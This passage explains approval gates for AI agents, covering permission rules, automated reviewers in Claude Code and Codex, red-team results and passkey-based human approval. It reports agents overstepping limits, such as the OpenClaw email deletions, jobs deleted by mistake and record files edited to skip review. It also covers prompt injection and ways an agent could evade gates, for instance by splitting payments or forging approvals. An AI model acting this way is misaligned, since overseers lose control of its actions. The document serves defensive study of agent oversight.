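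Suppose the company requires a manager's approval for any payment to a changed account, and forbids all payments to suppliers that its fraud team has put on hold. The calculation might go like this:

| Day | What has happened | Result of Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | The agent proposes a payment to the new account | Defer |
| Thursday | The fraud team puts the supplier on hold | No payment |
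| Friday | The manager, who has not heard about the hold, says yes | Deny |

In this case, the manager's approval is necessary but not sufficient to release the payment. If the manager's click had released it directly, the money would have gone on Friday. Without the hold, the same click would have led to "permit".

The second check can only use the facts and rules it has. If the company had no rule about holds, or the fraud team had recorded the hold in a spreadsheet that the system could not read, Friday's result would be "permit". If a rule allowed every payment with a manager's approval, the second check would never stop an approved payment. The design allows the system to stop a payment because of later information, but someone still has to decide in advance which information matters.

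Checking twice adds very little time to a two-day wait for a manager's approval. In Fatmi's test on a single computer, a decision took a median of 2.24 milliseconds. He also sent a million copies of one request through 64 parallel workers, and none caused a second execution.

Fatmi defines "coverage" as the share of attempts that did not run without a valid permit, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, this means about seven attempts in every 10,000 ran without one. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose, but he also reports that tens of thousands of deliberate attempts to bypass the system all failed, so the result is hard to interpret. These figures are not enough to establish that the gate is "non-bypassable", as *Faramesh* calls it, because they come from its own designer and were measured on one machine.

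### Permission modes in current products

Coding agents let users choose how often to be asked for approval. In Claude Code's manual mode, the runtime asks before most file edits, shell commands and network connections. Plan mode works much like xAI's and normally blocks edits to the source until the user approves the plan. Auto mode sends many actions to an automated reviewer instead of the user. Interactive sessions have normally started in auto mode since version 2.1.283.

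Approving a plan in Claude Code also sets the rules for carrying it out. One option approves the plan and has the user review each edit, which is a two-stage release control. Another approves the plan and switches to auto mode, so the user may not see another approval request. The two options are next to each other in the list, and both begin with "Yes". A user could also approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab, which normally changes the mode, approves the plan when it is waiting for an answer.

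OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, in a copy from May 2026, describes two separate settings for its coding agent, Codex. The sandbox limits what the agent's commands can reach, and the approval policy determines when the agent must ask for approval. Under the "untrusted" policy, only read-only commands known to be safe run without approval. Under "on-request", the agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going outside it. A "granular" policy keeps some kinds of approval request active and automatically rejects others.

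Codex's "never" policy turns off approval requests. This is fairly harmless if the sandbox limits the agent to reading files, but if the sandbox is also off, nothing restricts the agent's commands. Codex also asks for approval before calling any outside tool labelled as destructive, which protects the user only if the tool's developer labelled it honestly.

The designs differ most in who decides what happens when nobody answers:

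| System | Version or date | What holds the call | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Versions up to 2.1.311 | The permission mode and the user's rules | In auto mode, critical deletions fail after two minutes |
| Codex | May 2026 | The approval policy, alongside the sandbox | If an automated reviewer times out, the action does not run |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | April 2026 | A rule that the developer attaches to a tool | The call stays pending |
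| Cloudflare | June 2026 | A waiting step in a stored workflow | The developer sets the time limit and what follows |
| MCP | Revision of 28 July 2026 | The server, by ending the call and asking for input | The client does not retry, so the server has no call to complete |

The coding agents have a built-in way to stop for approval and resume. The other three are components for developers, so a careless developer can undo much of their protection.

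### "Ask me first" in a prompt

None of these mechanisms applies when the only safeguard is an instruction to the model, as when Summer Yue used the OpenClaw agent to manage her email. She asked it to suggest which emails it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. In February 2026 she connected it to her larger, primary inbox, and it deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes her ordering it to stop by instant message, but the model received those orders only as more text input.

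The weeks of good behaviour were evidence that the model usually followed the instruction on a small inbox, but they could easily be mistaken for evidence of an approval gate. Removing the instruction on a test account is one way to check whether the runtime itself holds the delete command for approval.

An agent can also lose an instruction when the software shortens a conversation that has grown too long for the model, a step known as compaction. In auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks an action if the user has said something like "don't push", meaning the agent should not send its code changes to a shared server. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove this restriction, because the reviewer looks for the user's message in the conversation each time. It advises users who need a firm guarantee to add a rule that denies the action. Something similar may have happened to Yue,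 since a large inbox makes for a long conversation.

Claude Code's plan mode does not always force the model to wait for approval. If a user starts a terminal session with the option to bypass permissions available, the software still instructs the model to plan without editing, but no longer blocks most of the edits it attempts. The user still sees plan mode, and a model that follows its instructions behaves the same way, so the difference appears only when the model tries to edit a file before approval.

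## What decides whether an action runs, stops or goes to a person?

When the agent proposes the 940-dollar payment, the runtime has to permit it, deny it or ask a person. Usually it applies rules written in advance, though some products now have a second AI model judge the action. Sending every action to a person would replace both methods but leads to approval fatigue, so good triggers select only the few actions that deserve a person's attention.

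### Allow, ask and deny

The simplest triggers are standing rules that match a tool's name or a command's text. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, an allow rule lets matching calls run, an ask rule sends them to the user, and a deny rule blocks them.

When two rules match the same call, the result depends on their order. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. In Anthropic's example, one rule denies every command for Amazon's cloud service and another allows only the command for listing stored files. Claude Code still blocks the listing command, because a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule.

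The software company Docker uses a different order for its agents. Docker's *Permissions* puts deny rules first, then allow, then ask, and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* proposes the same sequence. Suppose the company in the invoice example allows payments under 1,000 dollars and also has a rule to ask about any account that changed in the last 30 days. The 940-dollar payment to the account ending 9032 matches both rules:

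| Order of rules | First rule that matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deny, ask, allow (Claude Code) | Ask about changed accounts | The manager gets a request |
| Deny, allow, ask (Docker) | Allow payments under 1,000 dollars | The payment runs |

Claude Code's order is more cautious, but it makes exceptions difficult. If the company requires approval for all payments and adds an exemption for the electricity bill, the exemption never takes effect, and the manager has to approve the bill every month. A company that copied its rules unchanged from one product to the other could also start releasing payments that it used to hold.

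Developers can add their own checks through hooks, small programs that run before each tool call. According to Anthropic, a hook can deny a call, but the deny and ask rules still apply to any call a hook allows.

Who can change the settings also matters. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings file cannot switch a session into auto mode, in which an automated reviewer replaces most approval requests. Without that restriction, somebody could weaken a user's protection by persuading them to open a downloaded project.

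### One command, many effects

A rule that matches the text of a command fails when the same text can do different things. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command that usually deletes old build files and rebuilds the program. A separate file, the Makefile, determines what it deletes. In one of their example projects, the command removes only build files; in the other, the source code and its whole history. An approval request that showed only the command would look identical in both.

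A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` is broader still, since a Python program can delete files, read passwords or send data anywhere the user can. By June 2026, almost half of active Claude Code command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of those rules were about this broad. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode sets aside rules known to be this permissive, though no list of such rules can be complete.

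An alternative is to run the command first and decide based on what it does. Wu, Chen and their co-authors built Caper, which takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs the command there with the network switched off. Another model then receives a short report of the files the command changed, the passwords or keys it read, and the connections it attempted. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

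The test used 102 tasks in which an apparently ordinary tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, each paired with a harmless version that had the same request and command. Without the report, the reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. With the report, it blocked only 1.0% of them and stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. Stricter instructions could not have replaced the report, because the model had been relying on the command's text, which was the same in both versions.

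The researchers tested their own system, Caper, partly on tasks they had written. Caper works only where an action's effects can be contained and undone. It can't try out a bank transfer, for example, because restoring a snapshot wouldn't reverse the transfer at the bank. An attacker could also write a program that detects the test environment and does nothing harmful until it runs elsewhere.

### Amounts, destinations and totals

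For a payment, the arguments of the call, such as the amount, are more informative than the name of the tool. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a specification from APort Technologies that attaches limits to an agent's identity. The sample agent can spend up to 5,000 dollars per transaction and 25,000 a day, and can contact only listed web domains. If the service that checks the limits is unavailable, the runtime blocks the call. The specification also provides for sending a call to a person, but the company's own software did not yet do this in March 2026.

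APort tested the limits in a public challenge with a 5,000-dollar bounty. Attackers talked the model into misbehaving 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but none of 879 attempts succeeded under a restrictive one. These are a vendor's figures, but it makes sense that persuasion would work less well against a numerical limit than against a model. However, like a Patriot battery in automatic mode, the runtime acts on whatever meets its criteria, which can include a 940-dollar payment to a fraudster.

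A check on the destination would work better, provided that it compares the payment with the right record. In the invoice example, the agent updated the supplier's record before it rewrote the payment. If the rule uses that record, the account numbers match and the payment goes through. The rule has to use a record that the agent cannot change, or at least detect that the record changed that morning.

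An agent can also get around a limit on each payment by splitting a large one. If it cannot send 6,000 dollars, it can send 3,000 twice, so the daily cap has to apply to their total. Even then, 26 payments of 940 dollars fit under a 25,000-dollar cap, and the agent can start again the next day. The running total must also be correct at each decision, or two payments that arrive together could both pass when there is room for only one.

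Totals are harder to define when the actions differ in kind. Reading a customer list, compressing a file and sending an email are each ordinary, but together they may leak data. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends nested limits on files, network access and spending, which cap the total damage even when no single action looks dangerous.

Whether an agent can send data has to depend on both where the data is going and how sensitive it is. Anthropic reports that one of its agents, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it. In another incident, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. A rule about outside destinations would have missed this, because the token never left the company. A rule that recognises tokens would have caught it, but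 such rules rely on labels or familiar patterns, which summarising or re-encoding a file can easily remove.

### What can be undone, and what the user wanted

Reversibility is a sensible trigger because people can often correct a mistaken action if they can undo it. But whether they can undo it depends as much on the situation as on the command. For example, `git reset --hard` returns a project to its last saved version, which does no harm if everything is saved but could destroy a day's work if not. Auto mode's reviewer now receives the project's current status before it judges such commands.

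Information is a particular problem because it can't be taken back once someone else has it. Wu, Chen and their co-authors also tested YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and leaves it to undo any damage. On one set of tasks, harm occurred slightly more often with YoloFS (21.2%) than with no approval step (19.7%). The researchers point out that an agent can't take back a password it has already sent.

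The remaining trigger is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to somebody else. A rule blocking all deletions would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from cancelling the right job. Checking whether the user wanted this deletion requires interpreting the request, and some companies now use another model to do that.

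### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode sends only some actions to its reviewer. The runtime first applies the user's rules, and it lets read-only tools and edits to files inside the project run without review. Anthropic reasons that the user can inspect and undo those edits later with version control, which keeps a project's earlier versions. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project go to the reviewer.

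The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The runtime removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue its way to approval. It also removes tool output so that hostile text on a web page cannot reach the reviewer directly. But the reviewer may then lack facts it needs. If an agent deletes "job abc123", the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found that ID in a database or invented it. In the `make` example, the reviewer would see the command but not a Makefile that was already in the project.

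Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off, in which a monitor with too little context makes poor decisions and one with too much is slower, more expensive to run and easier to attack. Anthropic has since added selected facts to the monitor's context, such as whether the destination of a code upload is public or private.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is told to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the review moves to the second stage, where the model reasons about the same material before deciding. This saves time because most actions pass the first stage, and the second stage removes most false alarms.

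Anthropic measured the effect on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff and on 52 real cases of overreach:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage therefore cut false alarms by a factor of about 20, but let through more than twice as much overreach. A miss rate of 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

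In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The manager's approval of Monday's plan was limited in the same way.

The reviewer has more than 20 default rules on what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review on shared systems. An explicit request from the user can justify many of these actions, but not those in the "hard deny" category, which includes sending the user's code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denies.

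A separate check scans web pages, files and tool outputs for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read. The scan happens before the content reaches the agent. If a passage looks suspicious, the check adds a warning but still delivers the content. An attack therefore succeeds only if the text misleads the agent, either undetected or despite the warning, and the reviewer accepts the resulting action without having seen the text.

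When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the run if the agent is running unattended. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless calls to reach 20 blocks by accident, so the limit should seldom interrupt ordinary work. But the limit counts only blocked actions, so an agent could do harm without triggering it if the reviewer approved each step.

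### Tests that Anthropic arranged

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot and published its account on 13 July 2026. Its researchers inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data theft, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

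Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the stronger reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate on that set also started at 12%, it would have ended just below 8%, so the improvement doesn't seem to come only from memorising the attacks Apollo had shared.

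The miss rates come from Anthropic, and Apollo's account doesn't include any. Neither company states in its post whether Anthropic paid for the pilot. Anthropic also warns that 7% is not an estimate for everyday use, because testers designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, which has its own automated reviewer, Auto-review. The comparison used the versions available on 17 July 2026 and 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Trajectory had withheld from Anthropic. Testers ran each scenario ten times. A successful attack would have caused harm such as data theft or financial fraud.

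| Agent and model | Permission mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

Auto mode's result is impressive, but its reviewer had few attacks left to stop, because fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's models even with permission checks off. Most of the gap between the products therefore comes from the models that ran the agents. Auto-review, by contrast, seems to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

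Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than 720 independent tests would give, because the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are closely related. If each scenario counts as one independent test, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The testers used their own browser connection for both products, which left out any protection in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results in August.

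### Tests by outsiders

Independent researchers obtained much worse results with a different kind of task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to clean up or restart things in simulated company systems. Many of the requests were vague, like "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", and the systems also contained similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone. None of the tests involved an attacker.

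The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81%. The misses came by two routes:

| | Unauthorised actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to project files, which skip the reviewer | 51 | 51 |
| Actions that the reviewer judged | 91 | 64 (70%) |

When the agent could not find the usual command for a job, it often edited the file in which the system kept its records. This had the same effect as the command, but the runtime treated it as routine editing. The exemption for file edits assumes that project files contain only code that somebody will look at later, which is not true of a file that controls a live system.

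The reviewer also blocked 22 of the 69 legitimate actions it checked. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% with permission checks off, a small benefit given how many legitimate actions the reviewer blocked.

Ji and colleagues don't think their 81% contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their systems were simulated, each request ran once, and another Claude model judged which actions were authorised, although a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. The test also came before the changes that followed Apollo's pilot. It is therefore useful for identifying where auto mode fails, but not for estimating how often it fails today.

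In October, Wu, Chen and their co-authors included auto mode among the systems they compared with Caper. They ran Claude Code with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, so they tested Anthropic's design without its models. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the 102 tasks with a hidden harmful tool ended in harm. Replacing only the built-in reviewer with Caper cut that to 6.9%. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, the same replacement reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. The reduction was much smaller there, presumably because fewer of those tasks hide the harm inside a tool.

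*Ajar* (September 2026) tests whether defences can tell a correct call from a slightly wrong one. In one scenario, the agent had to update a rent. When the instructions were in the system prompt, the developer's standing text for the model, auto mode allowed the correct call and denied both of the wrong versions that the agent produced. When the instructions were in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call.

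This fits a design that treats the user's words as the source of authority, but it doesn't protect users from their own mistakes. If the finance manager believes the fraudulent email and tells the agent to pay the account ending 9032, the payment now matches the request, and a reviewer looking for overreach has no reason to stop it.

### What changed after August 2026

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, and a later version extended this to every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

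Willison, a software developer who writes about agent security, asked for more independent confirmation of the Trajectory results. On 27 August, Willison (2026) relayed an outside researcher's report of getting past auto mode. In a few runs, auto mode then blocked the agent's own attempt to shut down the harmful program. Willison agreed with the researcher that agents at risk of attack should run in a sandbox.

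### When asking is worth the cost

A simple calculation can help to decide which actions should go to a person. Asking is worthwhile when

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it is, d is the chance that the person catches it, and c is the cost of asking. The earlier 2% discount example used d = 1, since it assumed that holding the payment would always prevent the fraud.

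Suppose one action in 1,000 would cause a loss of 20,000 dollars, and each request takes two minutes of someone's time at 60 dollars an hour. The expected loss is then 20 dollars per action, and asking costs 2 dollars. These values are illustrative, but the two lower catch rates below come from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

| Reviewer | d | Expected saving per request | Smallest p that justifies asking |
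|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive (assumed) | 0.8 | $16.00 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Average tester | 0.136 | $2.72 | 1 in 1,360 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | $1.00 | 1 in 500 |

At these values, asking an attentive person is clearly worthwhile, but asking the average tester is barely so. If the person has already answered 50 requests, the burden of asking is twice the benefit.

A trigger improves the result by raising p among the actions that reach a person. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and an automated reviewer misses 17% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. It would flag 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly one flagged action in six would be harmful. Asking a person about each flagged action would save about 170 dollars per request, even with d at 0.05. The 17 missed harmful actions would be among more than 99,000 harmless ones,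 so asking the average tester about each unflagged action would save only 46 cents per request.

Even 46 cents is probably too high, because it assumes that people catch the reviewer's misses as often as they catch other dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the human testers caught six of them (about 5%), compared with 13.6% overall. Commands that look harmless to the model apparently often look harmless to people too. At a 5% catch rate, the saving is about 18 cents.

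The formula also treats each request as separate, but each one tends to make people less attentive to the next, so asking costs more than two minutes of salary. The value of p is also not fixed when somebody is trying to commit fraud. If the company asks only about payments above 1,000 dollars, a thief who learns this will send invoices for 940 dollars.

The formula works worst for catastrophic losses. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 20 billion dollars has an expected cost of 20,000 dollars, and few people could say whether the true chance is one in a million or one in 100 million. At the lower chance, with d at 0.05, asking would save an expected 10 dollars, which would still justify a 2-dollar request. But it would be strange to rely on a tired reviewer who misses 95% of dangerous actions when the loss would destroy the company. A deny rule or a hard limit on what the agent can reach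 makes more sense for such actions than a request for approval.

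## How can a system tell that an approval is real?

A request for approval protects nobody if the agent can answer it. In the formula for when to ask, d would be zero, even if the rules held the right payments. So when a "yes" arrives for the 940-dollar payment, the runtime needs to authenticate it, which means checking that it came from the person named as its sender.

The company wants to know that the manager's device sent the answer, that a person was there, that this person was the manager, that the manager meant to approve the payment, and that the manager had the authority to do so. Evidence for one of these often doesn't support the next. Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask for approval*, gives the example of a system that matches an employee's face and then labels a file transfer "human-approved". The match alone doesn't show that the employee was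 in the room, let alone that they agreed to send that file to that recipient.

### Device, presence, identity, intent and authority

WebAuthn is the web standard behind passkeys, which let people sign in with a phone, laptop or security key instead of a password. Its third version, Level 3, became an official recommendation of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) on 25 August 2026. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cover signing in to government services, and their volume on authentication has the number SP 800-63B-4. Both were written for signing in, so they support some of the company's five claims much better than others:

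| What the company wants to know | WebAuthn Level 3 | Biometric check on its own | NIST SP 800-63B-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the right device answer? | Yes, unless other devices hold a copy of the key | No | Yes, for devices that hold a cryptographic key |
| Was a person present? | Yes, through a touch or similar act | Only with a trusted sensor and a test for fakes | Yes, if the device requires an action each time |
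| Was it the enrolled person? | Partly, through a PIN or biometric | Probably | Partly, by combining a device with a PIN or biometric |
| Did they mean to approve this? | Only that they meant to use the passkey | No | Only that they meant to sign in |
| Did they have authority? | No | No | No |

WebAuthn checks that someone is present with a simple yes-or-no test, typically a touch, which anyone can pass. "User verification" also requires something like a PIN or a fingerprint, which the device checks itself. W3C (2025) warns that even this does not tell the website who the person is. It shows that the same user came back, and people who share a device and its PIN count as the same user. If a clerk uses the manager's device and PIN, the system cannot tell the clerk's approval from the manager's.

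NIST allows biometrics to confirm identity only in combination with a physical device. It requires that no more than one impostor in 10,000 match by chance, assuming the impostor makes no attempt to imitate the user. For deliberate fakes, it recommends only that fewer than 7% get through in testing. Faces and fingerprints are also not secret; anyone can photograph a face, for example. NIST bans voice comparison, which matters when a manager approves a payment by telephone. The call that Massachusetts recommends avoids this problem because it relies on the number dialled rather than the speaker's voice.

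To show intent, a person must act deliberately. A phone's camera can capture its owner's face while the owner is doing something else, so NIST requires a separate step in that case, such as tapping a button. That step shows only that the person meant to authenticate. W3C's definition of consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, but the device detects only the gesture.

When someone approves an action, the runtime has to check the company's own records for what that person may approve at that time, because people change jobs and their passkeys keep working. Gervais adds that the log should distinguish a new human decision from an action that ran under an earlier standing permission. Both may be legitimate, but only a new decision shows that somebody considered this particular payment.

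### One approval with a passkey

Before approving anything, the manager registers a passkey. The manager's device creates two linked keys, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the company's server. The private key signs data and the public key can only check those signatures, so a thief who copied the server's public keys could not use them to approve a payment.

W3C's *Web Authentication* describes what happens when the registered user returns. For the held payment, it would go like this:

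1. The server generates a random number, called a challenge, and sends it to the manager's browser.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the device that holds the passkey, along with the address of the website that asked.
3. The device shows a prompt, and the manager touches a sensor or enters a PIN.
4. The device uses the private key to sign a response. The signature covers the challenge, the website's address, and a record of whether the device detected a person and verified the user.
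5. The server checks the signature with the manager's public key and confirms that the challenge, the address and the record are what it expected.

In W3C's sample code, the challenge is 32 random bytes and the user has two minutes to respond. A passkey registered with the company is tied to the address of the company's website, so it does not work on an imitation of that site. A six-digit code that the user types in is not tied to any address, so NIST does not count it as resistant to phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into handing over their credentials.

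A valid signature shows the server that the manager's passkey signed this challenge. Whether the signature also covers the payment to the account ending 9032 depends on what the developer put into the request.

### Keeping the agent away from the passkey

The server cannot tell who touched the sensor, so an approval is reliable only if the device required a touch and the agent had no way to supply one. Cappalli (2025), an editor of WebAuthn, confirms that the standard does not allow authentication without any action by the user. But W3C also allows passkeys to be kept in ordinary software on a general-purpose computer. If an agent controls that computer, the rule's protection depends on how well the passkey software is isolated from the agent. A separate security key with a physical button gives much better protection, because an agent cannot press the button through a tool call.

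NIST wrote its rules on intent with malware in mind, but they fit agents well. The device itself must establish that the user responded, so a report from the application does not count. NIST also forbids sending authentication codes by email, because a password may be all that protects the inbox. An agent that handles the manager's email, as OpenClaw did for Summer Yue, would already have access to the inbox and could read the code meant to check it.

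Registering a passkey needs as much protection as approving an action. If an agent could add its own passkey to the manager's account, every signature it made with that passkey would pass the server's checks. W3C's draft of Level 3 allows a browser to create a passkey without a prominent prompt when the user has already consented. When a PIN or biometric is first used with a passkey, the draft advises the server to ask for another form of proof before relying on that PIN or biometric. A company can also require attestation, a signed statement from the device about its make and capabilities, and accept only hardware that it trusts. It would be sensible to carry out registration and these checks in a session that the agent cannot reach.

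### Old, late and repeated approvals

A genuine approval can still cause harm if someone uses it at the wrong time. Suppose someone records the manager's answer to Monday's payment request and presents it again on Wednesday. The signature is valid, but the random challenge prevents the reuse because Wednesday's request has a different number, which Monday's signature does not match. Engineers call this single-use number a nonce.

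An expiry time guards against an approval that arrives late, which the challenge doesn't do. The manager might approve a payment on Monday just as the bank's system goes down. By Friday the supplier may have sent a corrected invoice, but the approval still matches the original request. If the approval has expired by then, the payment won't go through.

The challenge and the expiry time do not prevent an approval from being used twice before it expires, so the server has to record the approvals it has accepted. For approvals through a separate device, NIST requires the process to finish within ten minutes and the server to accept each secret only once.

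A ten-minute limit can still work for a manager who is on a plane, because the request can stay open much longer than the approval lasts. The payment can wait for a week. When the manager opens the request, the server issues a new challenge that lasts two minutes, and the resulting approval expires soon afterwards. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, suggests that a five-minute approval for one narrowly defined action is easier to audit than a permission that remains active all afternoon.

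### Approval on a separate device

Sending the approval request to the manager's phone keeps it off the computer where the agent works. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard way to do this. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the device on which someone uses an application from the device on which they authenticate and give consent. The application contacts the identity server directly, over the "backchannel", without redirecting the user's browser between sites.

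In the invoice example, the runtime sends the identity server a request that names the manager. The server immediately returns an identifier for the request and sends a notification to the manager's phone. While the manager decides, the runtime repeatedly checks the server for an answer. According to Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow*, each check returns either a notice that the request is pending or, after approval, a token, a digital pass that the runtime can use to make the call. A sample response from Ping Identity, which sells identity software, sets an expiry time of 120 seconds and an interval of three seconds between checks, so the runtime would check about 40 times before time ran out.

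Auth0's *Secure "Human in the Loop" Interactions for AI Agents* applies CIBA to an agent that buys shares. The developer marks the trading tool as protected and writes a short message for the user's phone. Auth0, which sells identity software, claims that even a compromised agent can't carry out a sensitive action without explicit approval. That is true only if the agent can't trade without the token. An agent that also has the brokerage password can make the trade without the user's approval.

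In March 2026 IBM announced a version with Auth0 and Yubico, a maker of security keys. Routine actions by IBM's agents go ahead automatically, riskier ones go to a person through CIBA, and the most serious also require a tap on a Yubico key. IBM presents this as proof that a specific, verified human authorised the action, but in W3C's terms a tap proves only presence. Unless the key also requires a PIN or fingerprint, a colleague who borrowed it could tap it too. IBM's sample message, "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X", also leaves out the account number.

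Phone approvals are also vulnerable to repeated requests. Attackers have sent people so many sign-in requests that some approved one to stop the annoyance. Some systems tried to prevent this by showing a number on both screens for the user to compare, but users could approve without comparing. NIST no longer accepts that method and now requires the user to transfer the number from one device to the other, for example by typing it in.

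This remedy is awkward for agents. Copying a number from one screen to the other works when the user has just started to sign in and is looking at both. A manager whose agent proposes a payment at night hasn't started anything and may have only the phone. The company could require the manager to open the request on a second screen, but that would remove much of the convenience. The company can at least follow NIST's advice to limit how many notifications the server sends. If an agent can also operate the phone, using a second device achieves very little.

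### Codes that work once

Passkeys are secure because nobody knows how to solve certain mathematical problems quickly enough to break them. Armed forces wanted authentication that would stay secure however powerful the enemy's computers were, and this led to a theory of one-time authentication codes. In *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, Anderson compares these codes to the "test keys" that once protected money transfers by telegraph. The sender adds a short tag to the message, and only someone who shares the secret key can work out the right tag.

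Suppose the manager and the bank meet and choose two random four-digit numbers for Wednesday's payment. The manager will send the tag 4827 with a yes or 1093 with a no. A forger who knows the arrangement but not the numbers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the tag for yes. A faster computer does not help, because there is nothing to calculate. If the forger sees the manager send "no, 1093", the chance of guessing the other tag is still 1 in 10,000, because the two numbers are unrelated. But a hundred different guesses would raise the chance to 1 in 100, so the bank has to limit the number of tries.

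If the manager and the bank use the same numbers again on Thursday, anyone who saw 4827 on Wednesday can approve Thursday's payment, whereas a forger would otherwise have a 1 in 10,000 chance.

Listing a tag for every possible message soon becomes impractical, so the two sides can share a formula:

tag = remainder when (a × message + b) is divided by 10,007

Here a and b are secret random numbers from 0 to 10,006. For simplicity, let the message be just the amount, and let a be 1,234 and b be 5,678. The tag for 940 dollars is then 4826. A forger who sees that tag learns nothing useful about the tag for any other amount, because every possible value of a fits it equally well with some value of b, so the chance of forging another amount is 1 in 10,007. If the manager uses the same key for 941 dollars, the tag is 6060. The two tags differ by 1,234, which is a, and the forger can then work out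 b, so each message needs a new key.

Even if a key is used only once, an attacker can alter a message if the tag does not depend on all of it. In Anderson's example, a commander sends a number that means "attack Russia" if it is even and "attack China" if it is odd. The order counts as authentic if dividing the number by 337 leaves a secret remainder. An enemy who has seen no orders has a 1 in 337 chance of forging one. But the remainder does not depend on which country the order names, so an enemy who intercepts a genuine order can always change the target.

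A forged four-digit tag has a one in 10,000 chance of passing, the same as NIST's limit for false biometric matches, but the tag's guarantee is stronger because it holds against a determined forger who knows everything except the key. However, the two sides need a fresh secret for every message. The bank also has to know the manager's numbers to check them, so a dishonest bank employee could forge a perfect approval. A passkey avoids this because the server only ever has the public key.

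### When a genuine message is wrong

*Authenticating the Authenticators* (Schneier, 2011) quotes an account of Major Hering, an American officer who asked how a missile crew could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Schneier comments that any chain of authentication rests on trust. A similar problem has occurred twice in American civil warning systems, when authorised operators sent the public authentic messages that were untrue.

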